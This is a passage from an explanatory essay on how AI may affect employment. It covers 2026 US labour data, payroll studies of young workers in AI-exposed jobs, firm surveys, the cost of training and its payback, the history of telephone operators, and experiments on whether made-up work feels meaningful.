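Unions can win similar protection by contract. The Writers Guild of America West, which represents screenwriters, has negotiated limits on when studios can make writers use AI and rules about disclosing its use.

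It can be hard to tell a reserved job from a relational one while the law is in force. Suppose an AI can draw up a will for $5, but the law requires a lawyer's approval, which costs $200. If the law dropped that requirement and most clients kept paying the $200, the job would be relational. If they stopped, the job had depended on the requirement. A rule that requires only a signature protects very few jobs, because one lawyer could sign hundreds of wills a day. To employ many lawyers, the law would have to set a minimum time per will, like the one that the poster on The Motte wanted for X-rays.

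Some jobs are reserved for people because of beliefs about who should have power. Most voters would probably object to an AI judge or legislator, even a very good one. Trammell told Patel that he considers all such restrictions transitional. People have organised their politics in many ways, from small bands of hunter-gatherers to empires, and he expects AI-run systems to prevail once they are much more efficient. But less efficient institutions can last a long time. English courts have used juries for about eight hundred years, although a single judge could have reached most of the verdicts faster.

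## What employment data show so far

The economy that Restrepo and Trammell describe does not exist yet. But economists have had four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to study employment while AI can do some of people's work. Most of their data come from the United States, where total employment has held up but young people have found it harder to get some kinds of office job.

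### The national figures

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The Labor Department also lowered its job figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

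The unemployment rate still fell slightly because people left the labour force, which consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in a month and 1 million in a year. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it and employers can find few others to hire. A shortage of workers could explain the weak job growth, but it fits less well with pay, which rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%.

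The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work, so Noahpinion prefers the prime-age employment rate, the share of all people aged 25–54 who have a job. In September 2026 it was close to its record high. This rate should have fallen if AI had already pushed large numbers of people out of work, though it leaves out everyone under 25.

Office work showed some signs of recovery in the autumn. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that the job openings rate reached 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024. Finance and insurance had 162,000 more openings than in September, and professional and business services had 108,000 more. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) adds that professional and business services gained about 70,000 jobs in October, out of a first estimate of 165,000 for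 the whole economy. One good month is limited evidence, though, and the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

### White-collar jobs that employers never created

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if their number had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

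The estimate depends heavily on the trend, because the researchers project it about seven years ahead. If white-collar employment had been on course to grow half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, the shortfall would be about 350,000 instead of 1.5 million. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, puts the shortfall at twice the November figure. It covers finance, insurance, information, professional services and business services. Levanon argues that actual employment should be compared with what it would have been without generative AI. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe that economy, and the difference between the two estimates shows how much the choice of baseline and industries matters.

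The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the whole shortfall. These five industries usually add jobs outside recessions, but they lost jobs overall in the three years to February 2026, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that this began long before AI threatened widespread job losses. ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023, and few firms had probably reorganised their work around it. The Burning Glass researchers mention higher interest rates and a correction after companies overhired during the pandemic as other possible causes.

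One of their findings more directly suggests an effect of AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but it hardly changed across the economy as a whole. A general slowdown would not obviously explain this difference.

### Measuring exposure

To separate AI's effects from those of interest rates and the pandemic, economists compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) built a widely used measure of exposure from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. They asked whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task scores 1 if the model could do this by itself, ½ if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure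 is the average score of its tasks. If three of its ten tasks score 1, four score ½ and the rest score 0, its exposure is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5.

A high exposure score does not mean a job is in danger, because saved time can lead to more or fewer workers, as with the house surveys. GPT-4, released in 2023, made many of the ratings, and they don't account for AI agents that can finish a project alone. Some occupations in the low-exposure group may now be quite exposed, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

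Exposed occupations also differ from others in that they mostly employ graduates, pay well and allow people to work from home. Anything other than AI that has hurt such jobs since 2022 can therefore look like an effect of AI.

Other measures count what people do with AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by task, and separates uses that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. But these data cover only one company's customers, and the first release included only its consumer app. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, surveyed American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, asking about the ten most important tasks in each person's occupation. The survey covers every AI product a worker might use, but it would miss tasks that employers had fully automated, since no worker would be left to report them.

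### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of job loss comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5–5 million full-time American workers. It includes only firms that were in the records throughout January 2021 to June 2026, and it divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using Eloundou's scores.

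Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

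The 19% gap combines a fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations with a rise in other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of those in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Of every 100 people aged 22–25 in the data in 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed groups and 43 in the other three. By June 2026 the numbers were roughly 51 and 47, so young people's total employment had fallen by only about 2%. Anyone who failed to get an exposed job and took a less exposed one instead added to both changes. Employment rose in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35–40, so young workers still fell behind.

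The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost these jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Their base pay changed little compared with that of other workers, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The best reason to suspect that AI has reduced young people's employment is that the declines vary with age and with how people use AI. Using Anthropic's data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen by about 10% among 22–25-year-olds for each standard deviation of automating use, by about 4% among 26–30-year-olds, and by close to zero among people over 50. Uses that help people do their work had no clear effect on the young and were associated with slightly higher employment among workers in their forties.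 This resembles the difference between automation and augmentation patents that Autor and colleagues found over eight decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate offers, but not what people learn through experience.

Other explanations do not fit so easily, with one exception. The table compares employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group with that in the least exposed. The researchers repeated the calculation for two samples of firms while holding other characteristics of the occupations constant.

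| What the researchers held constant | Gap, firms in the data since 2018 (percentage points) | Gap, firms in the data since 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| How much of the work people do from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Holding education constant cuts the gap by at least half and leaves an estimate too imprecise to distinguish confidently from chance. Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' schooling and made them less attractive to hire, the smaller estimates are closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces what people learn at university, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect, so the larger estimates are better.

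Employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. Some of that fall was a return to normal, but the exposed occupations were back at roughly their earlier position by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.

A larger doubt is whether ADP's customers are typical, since they are mostly bigger firms and the sample contains too many workers in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the difference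 between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that revisions to the government survey's population weights account for part of it. They also cite Tucker's analysis of government administrative records, which shows broadly similar patterns by age and industry.

Remote work may also contribute to young workers' difficulties in office jobs. Two papers described by Axios attribute those difficulties to remote work rather than AI. Beginners may be harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job adverts, found that AI exposure predicts much less once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The difference in data probably explains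 the disagreement.

Unemployment figures give some support to the idea that young graduates are struggling, whatever the cause. According to New York Fed data in University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* (2026), 5.6% of graduates aged 22–27 were unemployed in March 2026, compared with 4.2% of all workers. Before 2022, young graduates usually had a lower unemployment rate than all workers.

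AI has probably reduced hiring of young people for some office jobs at large firms. The age pattern is hard to explain otherwise. But the national effect could plausibly range from about 2 percent to almost 20 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

### What firms report

Another way to measure AI's effect is to ask employers. The best American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026.

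Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the question asked. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports rates of about 18% for firms, 41% for workers and 78% in a survey of senior leaders. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and started asking whether they used it in any business function. Shortly before the change, the adoption rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, which implies a rate of just under 10%. Much of the jump to 18% therefore comes from the new wording.

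Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a special set of questions added to the survey. They found that firms using AI employ 32% of workers, because big firms are further ahead in adopting it. But 57% of firms using AI do so in three or fewer functions, such as sales and marketing.

Most firms report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. In the Census figures that Noahpinion cites, 44% of firms using AI said it supplemented or improved work an employee already did, far more than said it had taken over an employee's task. Among firms where AI had changed employment, more reported an increase than a decrease. Modern Distribution Management's *Census*, which covers the same survey, reports that only 2% of firms using AI had reduced employment because of it.

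These figures count firms instead of jobs. A design studio that hires one person counts as much as a bank that cuts 1,000, and there are many more small firms than big ones. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more inclined to add technical jobs. On balance, the executives expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI across more of their functions were more likely to report job cuts, but they found no such pattern for its use by individual workers. Perhaps a firm has to reorganise whole departments before it can do without people, and few firms have done so.

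Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are roughly consistent, because a firm that produces 0.8% more with workers who each produce 1.4% more needs about 0.6% fewer workers. In the task model's terms, the executives expected the displacement effect to be slightly larger than the productivity effect. Their employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

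A 0.7% cut in US employment would be about a million jobs, far fewer than Amodei has warned about. But most of these executives had not yet seen any effect of AI at their own firms, so their forecasts are based on little experience.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) studied what companies did instead of what they expected. According to Noahpinion, they found that companies that adopt more AI tend to hire people rather than replace them, even for entry-level jobs. The productivity effect would produce this pattern inside a firm. But companies with growing sales are more likely both to buy AI and to hire, so AI may not be the cause of the hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem for comparisons of adopters with other firms in general. They add that firms that have not adopted AI may change their hiring in anticipation of it, which would make them a poor comparison group.

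### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Employers have attributed roughly 200,000 American layoffs to AI since mid-2023, a figure that Noahpinion quotes from The Economist. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1% of their workers every month, or roughly 1.6 million people. Over three years that comes to nearly 60 million, so employers attributed about one in 300 of these job losses to AI.

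The true share could be lower or higher. A company that hired too many people in 2021 has a reason to blame AI when it cuts jobs, because investors may then see the cuts as a sign of efficiency rather than the correction of a mistake. Other companies may prefer not to mention AI, since replacing people with software angers staff and politicians. An employer that stops hiring juniors doesn't have to give a reason.

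Some evidence points to layoffs beyond those employers announce. Hyman and colleagues (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive signs that college-educated workers in California with high AI exposure were more likely to be laid off. The national layoff rate is near a historic low, so this can't yet be happening on a large scale.

### Fears and job losses among workers

Workers are often afraid of AI. Hartley and colleagues (2026) compared people's fear of losing their job to AI with what had happened to their employment. According to Noahpinion's description of the results, people in jobs more exposed to AI and people who spent more of their working day using it were more afraid, but the researchers found no link between exposure and actual job loss.

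This is fairly good evidence that AI has not yet caused widespread layoffs. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because a graduate who was never hired as an accountant doesn't count as laid off. The results also don't show that the fears are mistaken. A translator who uses AI every day may have a good idea of what it will soon be able to do, but a survey taken now can only show whether what she fears has already happened.

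Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, journalism and teaching. They matched the answers with official records of pay and hours, which are more reliable than survey answers. In the 2025 version of the study, they found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time.

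The Danish data end in 2024, so they cover workers using chatbots, not firms using AI agents. They do cast doubt on large early effects, because payroll records should have shown a change if AI had already been transforming these occupations by then. Half a year later, the shortfall among young workers in the American payroll data was already 15%.

### Jobs that AI has created

The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about 1 million American jobs, according to Noahpinion. Some of these jobs are in building and equipping data centres. Since 2023, the five industries most closely involved, including electrical contracting, have added about 320,000 more jobs than broader trends would suggest. Average hourly earnings in electrical-equipment manufacturing rose by more than 13% in the year to June.

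Other jobs are in offices, where companies now employ "heads of AI" and engineers who adapt models to each customer's needs. According to LinkedIn, adverts for such posts have roughly doubled since 2023–24. These new tasks are examples of the reinstatement effect, but they are still a small part of the labour market. Preliminary work by Levanon suggests that about 1% of professional jobs are AI jobs.

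Levanon also calculates that professional occupations close to the AI boom, such as engineers, software developers and data scientists, have about 730,000 more jobs than their earlier trend implies. He and his institute used the same kind of calculation to find millions of missing office jobs, and both results depend on the years used to set the trend. If 2023 was an unusual year for hiring software developers, a trend that starts or ends there will be misleading. Anyone who accepts one estimate should accept the other, unless they have a reason to think one trend is more reliable.

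The construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building. Suppose a data centre needs 1,500 builders for two years and then 150 people to run it. If companies start one every year, 3,000 builders always have work. If they stop, all 3,000 will need other work within two years, and only the operators' jobs will remain. This demand for electricians therefore depends on investment in AI, unlike the demand that would come from AI making other products cheaper.

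New kinds of job may also be harder for statisticians to find than old ones. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* (2026) warns that standard labour data do not capture work that comes from new technologies well, so The Economist's estimate, or any other, could be too low.

### How the results fit together

The estimates of about 1.5 million missing jobs and about 1 million new ones could both be roughly right, because they describe different workers. A new job for an electrician on a data centre in Texas doesn't help a graduate in Chicago who wanted to be an accountant. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) notes that the jobs under most threat are a small part of employment and that large sectors have often shed jobs while the economy as a whole did well.

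People aged 22–25 are less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP data, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% therefore removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the data. A loss that size can matter a great deal to the people affected and still be too small to notice in the unemployment rate.

Reduced hiring can also shrink a group without any layoffs. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts. Every year 30% of them leave or move up, and the firm hires 30 more. If it starts hiring only 26 a year, it will have 96 juniors after one year and about 90 after four. Because nobody lost a job, a study of job losses like the one by Hartley and colleagues would find no effect, even though the firm has about 10% fewer junior jobs.

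Results for firms and for industries can also differ because firms that adopt AI may take customers from those that don't. Suppose there are two translation agencies with 100 translators each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices, wins customers from the other and grows to 120 translators, while the other shrinks to 60. A researcher who looks only at adopters will find that AI raised employment by 20%, although the industry has lost a tenth of its jobs. So Kharazian and colleagues could be right about companies that use AI even if employment falls across their industry.

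Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain more of the total white-collar shortfall than of the gap among young workers. Office industries hired heavily when borrowing was cheap and slowed when it became expensive, which would affect a company whether or not it used AI. But interest rates did little to explain which young workers lost out. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates affect overall employment but poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked.

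### How far this evidence reaches

None of these researchers could observe an economy in which AI does most tasks. Fewer than one in five American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and most of those used it for only a few functions. The newest payroll data end in June 2026, five months before the release of the model that completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a professional standard.

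The models of full automation don't predict mass unemployment at this stage either. In both Korinek and Suh's example and the house survey example, workers can do well until machines take over most or all of the tasks. A good labour market in 2026 is therefore about what optimists would expect, and pessimists who believe these models would expect it too.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues now plan to update their main figures every month, so they should notice quickly if employers start hiring young people again, or if the gap spreads to workers in their thirties. A spread to older workers would count against the idea that experience protects people from AI. Data on an occupation in which AI can do nearly every task and no law requires a human worker would be even more informative. If demand for its product grew a lot and human employment still fell, that would be direct evidence against the hope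 that growing demand will keep people in work.

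## Whether the jobs that remain would be careers

A graduate who can't find a first job as an analyst may take work in a shop. She is employed, but she has lost the usual start of a career.

Her career, like the radiologist's, would have needed a skill that stays scarce and an employer willing to train beginners. Anyone who loses a job mid-career also needs another one that uses some of what they know. Even then, the work may not feel worth doing. The idea that people can be content in made-up jobs is easiest to test by checking whether the work feels worth doing, and a few experiments come close to that.

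### How long a skill has to last

Suppose training costs someone $40,000 a year in fees and lost pay, and afterwards she earns $20,000 a year more than she would have without it. A four-year course costs $160,000, which takes eight years to earn back. If AI makes the skill cheap less than 12 years after she starts the course, she loses money on it. In general, the skill has to stay scarce for:

years of training × (1 + yearly cost ÷ yearly gain in pay)

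The table shows how long that is, counting from the first day of training, if each year of training costs $40,000.

| Length of training | Pay rises by $20,000 a year | Pay rises by $40,000 a year | Pay rises by $80,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Four years | 12 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| Ten years | 30 years | 20 years | 15 years |

If AI could do every task within five years, as in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, only the six-month course would pay. (The sum leaves out interest, which would make the wait longer, and any pleasure in learning.)

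Nobody knows the date in advance, and this uncertainty discourages long training. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI catches up with the skill. The student on the four-year course then has a 66% chance of finishing before it does. She can expect about six and a half years of higher pay, but she needs eight to break even. A one-year course needs only two years of higher pay to break even, and she can expect about nine. She would sensibly choose the short course, even though the long one might turn out well. If most people did the same, there could be plenty of jobs but few in which skill builds up over decades.

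### Gradual and jumpy transitions

A skill does not become cheap as soon as AI can match it, because the compute may have more valuable uses. Restrepo describes two extreme paths to AGI, one limited by compute and the other by software.

On the gradual path, AI can do the work before there is enough compute to make that worthwhile. An accountant, for example, might check ledgers, advise on tax and negotiate with the tax authority, with each task needing more compute than the last. AI takes over the ledgers first. Her pay slips for a while as she moves her hours to the other two tasks, and then it recovers. The same happens when AI takes over tax advice. AI starts on the negotiations only once her pay has risen to what the compute would cost, so her pay does not drop suddenly. From then on, it follows the price of compute.

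On the jumpy path, compute is plentiful and each task is automated as soon as someone works out how. The accountant's pay may jump up or down when she loses the first two tasks, and it always falls when she loses the last one. Just before that, her pay may be very high, because the economy needs more of her work and has no other way to get it.

Careers are easier to plan on the gradual path. AI automates tasks in order of the compute they need, so a student could at least guess which will last. On the jumpy path, the order depends on research breakthroughs, and a skill can pay the most shortly before it stops being scarce.

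Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the jumpy path and points to the building trades. Construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than on other sites, and some electricians make $260,000. The rental price of chips also fits the jumpy path. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute falls steadily on the gradual path but can jump on the jumpy one. Patel noted on his podcast that Nvidia's H100 costs more to rent than three years ago, although the world now has far more compute. Restrepo expects that the real path could mix the two.

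The premium on data-centre sites is about $20,000 a year. A qualified electrician can earn it immediately, but someone who started a four-year course in 2026 at $40,000 a year would need it to last until 2038 to recover the cost. Apprentices earn while they learn. If each year of training cost them $10,000, the premium would have to last until 2032.

### Who trains the seniors

Apprenticeships work because beginners do something useful while they learn. In *the messy middle*, Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, worries about professions in which AI takes over the useful work. She imagines a law firm with only partners. AI does the document review, research and drafting that junior lawyers used to do, so the firm keeps about as many partners, makes more profit per partner and hires far fewer juniors, which shuts out people who would have spent ten years working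 their way up.

A firm that stopped hiring juniors might not notice a problem for years. Suppose it has 50 partners who each serve for 25 years, so two retire every year. If one in five juniors makes partner after ten years, the firm has to hire ten juniors a year to replace them. If it stopped hiring today, the juniors it already had would fill the vacancies for the next decade.

Even a firm that saw the shortage coming might not pay to prevent it. Suppose a junior costs $150,000 a year, including the time partners spend supervising, and does work worth $140,000. Training a partner over ten years then costs the firm a net $100,000. If AI can do the same work for $20,000, the junior's work is worth only that much, and the net cost of training rises to $1.3 million. Once trained, the lawyer can leave for a rival that paid nothing, so each firm would prefer that others do the training. Juniors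 could pay for it themselves by accepting very low wages, but that raises the yearly cost in the payback calculation.

AI could also make training faster. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argues that AI can extend expertise to more workers, and Kinder accepts that it might shorten retraining, though she is sceptical. If AI cut the law firm's training from ten years to three, the cost would fall from $1.3 million to $390,000, still almost four times what the firm paid when juniors' work helped cover their pay.

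This solution is limited because an AI that can explain to a junior why her contract is badly drafted can probably also draft a good one. Where AI is the best teacher of a skill, that skill may therefore be close to losing its value. This is less true of physical work, since software can tell an apprentice how to fix a boiler but can't do the repair itself. Faster training also lets more people offer the skill, which is good for clients but lowers the pay of those who have it.

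Kinder concedes that cheaper legal work could bring in so many new clients that firms need as many lawyers as before, but she considers this an empirical question and doesn't want to rely on it. Tyler Cowen is gloomier about people near the top. In a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, published as Cowen (2026) in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he discussed the professionals who went to good schools, followed the rules and now earn a fortune in London's law, finance and consulting firms. He suggested that two-thirds of them could be "toast" within 20 to 25 years, though he expects them to find other well-paid work. He thinks they will lose out to people who throw themselves into AI, such as a 15-year-old with terrible grades who had asked him for a grant for his AI company.

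If Cowen is right, young people may need a different career ladder. The 15-year-old doesn't need a firm to train him, but most people are not like him, and Cowen expects such enthusiasts to remain a "special class".

### What happened to the telephone operators

The best historical evidence on people who lose a career to a machine concerns American telephone operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened to them after AT&T switched their city to dial telephones, which let callers connect their own calls. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually switched all at once, and similar cities switched at different times. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

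Most operators were young women, who are hard to follow from one census to the next because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the census ten years later. They compared operators in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not, and also with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, women from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, and those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women from these cities who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have been in.

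The 5% probably understates the loss. The census did not ask about income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the typical pay of each woman's occupation instead of her own pay. A former operator who became a badly paid secretary would be counted as earning a typical secretary's pay. In a 1933 government report on 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had found work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

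Women who entered the labour market after the change did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women elsewhere, because other employers hired more typists, secretaries and waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places hit hard by the Great Depression.

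This complicates Imas's use of the study on Patel's podcast, where he said the operators found new work at lower salaries and were "mostly underemployed". That describes some of the women who were already operators, but not the next generation. When dial telephones replaced operators, newcomers adapted and mid-career workers suffered most. In the recent payroll data on AI, young people have lost ground while experienced workers have not. One likely reason is that AT&T removed nearly the whole job, whereas AI has so far taken over more of beginners' work than of experienced workers'.

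The operators are an encouraging example for an economy that automates one occupation at a time. At the peak, only about 2% of young women with jobs were operators, so other employers could absorb the next generation. Those employers might struggle to do so if AI were learning the typists' and secretaries' work at the same time.

### The messy middle

Kinder's "messy middle" is the period between today's mostly intact labour market and a future in which AI does nearly everything and society is rich enough to share the proceeds. She expects this period to last years or even decades, because airports, hospitals and building sites will still need people. She thinks the jobs lost during it will mainly be well-paid office jobs.

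She describes two people she met. One, a senior official in her late forties at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, earned about $200,000 until the government dismantled the agency. The most realistic new career the official had found was teaching, at about $80,000. The other, a semiconductor engineer in his early sixties, had also earned about $200,000. He now makes $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber, a job that driverless taxis are starting to take over.

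Neither of them lost their job to AI, and two cases are weak evidence, but they illustrate how hard it is for older workers to earn back the cost of retraining. The engineer had planned to retire in five years. If training cost $40,000 a year and the gain afterward was $20,000 a year, no course longer than about 20 months could pay for itself before then.

Learning a trade doesn't solve the problem for everyone. Kinder points out that plumbers earn good money partly because there are few of them. If large numbers of lawyers and consultants retrained, either a shortage of trainers would hold them up or wages in the trades would collapse. She adds that retraining programmes for factory workers had a very poor record. By her estimate, the United States lost about 8 million manufacturing jobs over three decades and gained more than five times as many in other sectors, yet many former factory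 workers never recovered the pay or standing they had lost.

She also opposes sending everyone a cheque during this period. A cheque big enough to replace a consultant's salary would give nurses and cleaners a reason to stop working while society still needs them, and a smaller one would leave the consultant furious. She wants help to go to the people who lose their jobs, though she admits this is hard to do well.

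Trammell thinks the window for such a period may be narrow. If AI can automate enough jobs to cause a political crisis, he expects the economy to be growing fast enough to compensate people. The exception is so-so automation, where AI costs only slightly less than the workers it replaces. Imas fears a slow "drip" of people into worse-paid jobs, because governments respond to emergencies and the drip would never look like one. Even if fast growth made it possible to replace the engineer's income, employers still wouldn't want the engineer's thirty years of experience.

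### A job that researchers made up

Some people would accept a lower income, or live on payments, if they could still do something that felt worthwhile. Altman is confident that work that would look fake to us could feel worthwhile to them. A field experiment in Bangladesh comes unusually close to testing his claim, because the researchers invented the job.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. They cannot legally hold formal jobs in Bangladesh, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. One group got a job that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. Another got the same amount for answering a short weekly survey. The control group got 50 taka for the survey.

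The job was to walk around the neighbourhood four times a day and record what 15 neighbours were doing, such as eating, praying or sitting idle. It took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to provide better services.

The workers improved by 0.21 units compared with the control group on an index that combined depression, stress, self-worth and other measures. People who got only the cash improved by 0.06, which could have been chance. Depression fell among workers by almost as much as the initial difference between refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence and those who had not. At the end, about two-thirds of the workers were willing to give up cash payments to keep working for a while without pay.

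The workers also came to feel more valuable to their families. The cash group brought home the same money, so earning it seems to have mattered. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the social side of the work or its benefit to the community explained the gains, but they had not designed the experiment to separate these causes.

This partly supports Altman, more than his critics might expect. The refugees had been spending about eight hours a day napping or idle, so almost any activity might have helped. The job was part-time, lasted two months and had an undemanding employer. The workers were not told that a camera could have counted their neighbours better than they did. An earlier version of the study, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), reported that the benefits were concentrated among men.

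### Work that ends up in the shredder

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, tested how people react when their work is obviously pointless. They paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of the letter s on sheets of random letters. The first sheet earned 55 cents, and each later sheet earned 5 cents less than the one before, until the student chose to stop.

In one experiment, ignoring students' work discouraged them almost as much as shredding it. One group wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. These students completed nine sheets on average. The average was 6.8 for students whose sheets the experimenter put on a pile without looking, and 6.3 for students whose sheets the experimenter put straight into a shredder.

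In another experiment, 40 Harvard students built Lego figures for a falling rate of pay. When the finished ones piled up on the desk, students built an average of 10.6 figures. When the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next, the average was 7.2.

These were small experiments with students who spent perhaps an hour or two on the task, so they are weak evidence about a working life. They suggest that very little is needed to make dull work tolerable, since having someone glance at the work and file it in a folder was enough. That helps the case for made-up jobs. But the experiments also suggest that people do less once they can see that nobody uses what they produce. A worker who knows that an AI has already done the same task better is in a similar position to the students who watched their work being shredded.

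A visitor to India once described a bank doorman whose whole job was to open the door for customers using the cash machine, while a second man gave directions and a third stood guard. The visitor doubted that the job gave him any sense of meaning. Perhaps it did, if he was supporting a family and felt valued at home, as the refugees did. But it is hard to see how the job could be a career, because after twenty years he would open the door about as well as he did in his first month.

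### Being missed

Restrepo writes that work has given people the sense that they would be missed, which pay doesn't measure. He thinks AGI would take that sense away. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI it would barely be affected.

Restrepo is describing workers as a group. Most individual workers are already replaceable, and a brand consultant who resigns may have a successor within a month. People usually feel missed by particular colleagues, customers and relatives, and AGI need not change that. A child might miss her piano teacher terribly even if the teacher's absence barely affected economic output. Restrepo also says that live performance and hospitality could still offer familiar and meaningful work. His point is stronger for people such as engineers, farmers and scientists, who take pride in being useful to strangers.

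Cowen expects the opposite problem. He told the DeepMind audience that we will be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, because people will have to rebuild every institution around AI. The United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity, he said, and he expects AI to take less time than that but much more than a year or two. He expects many jobs in gathering data for AI, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adopt the technology.

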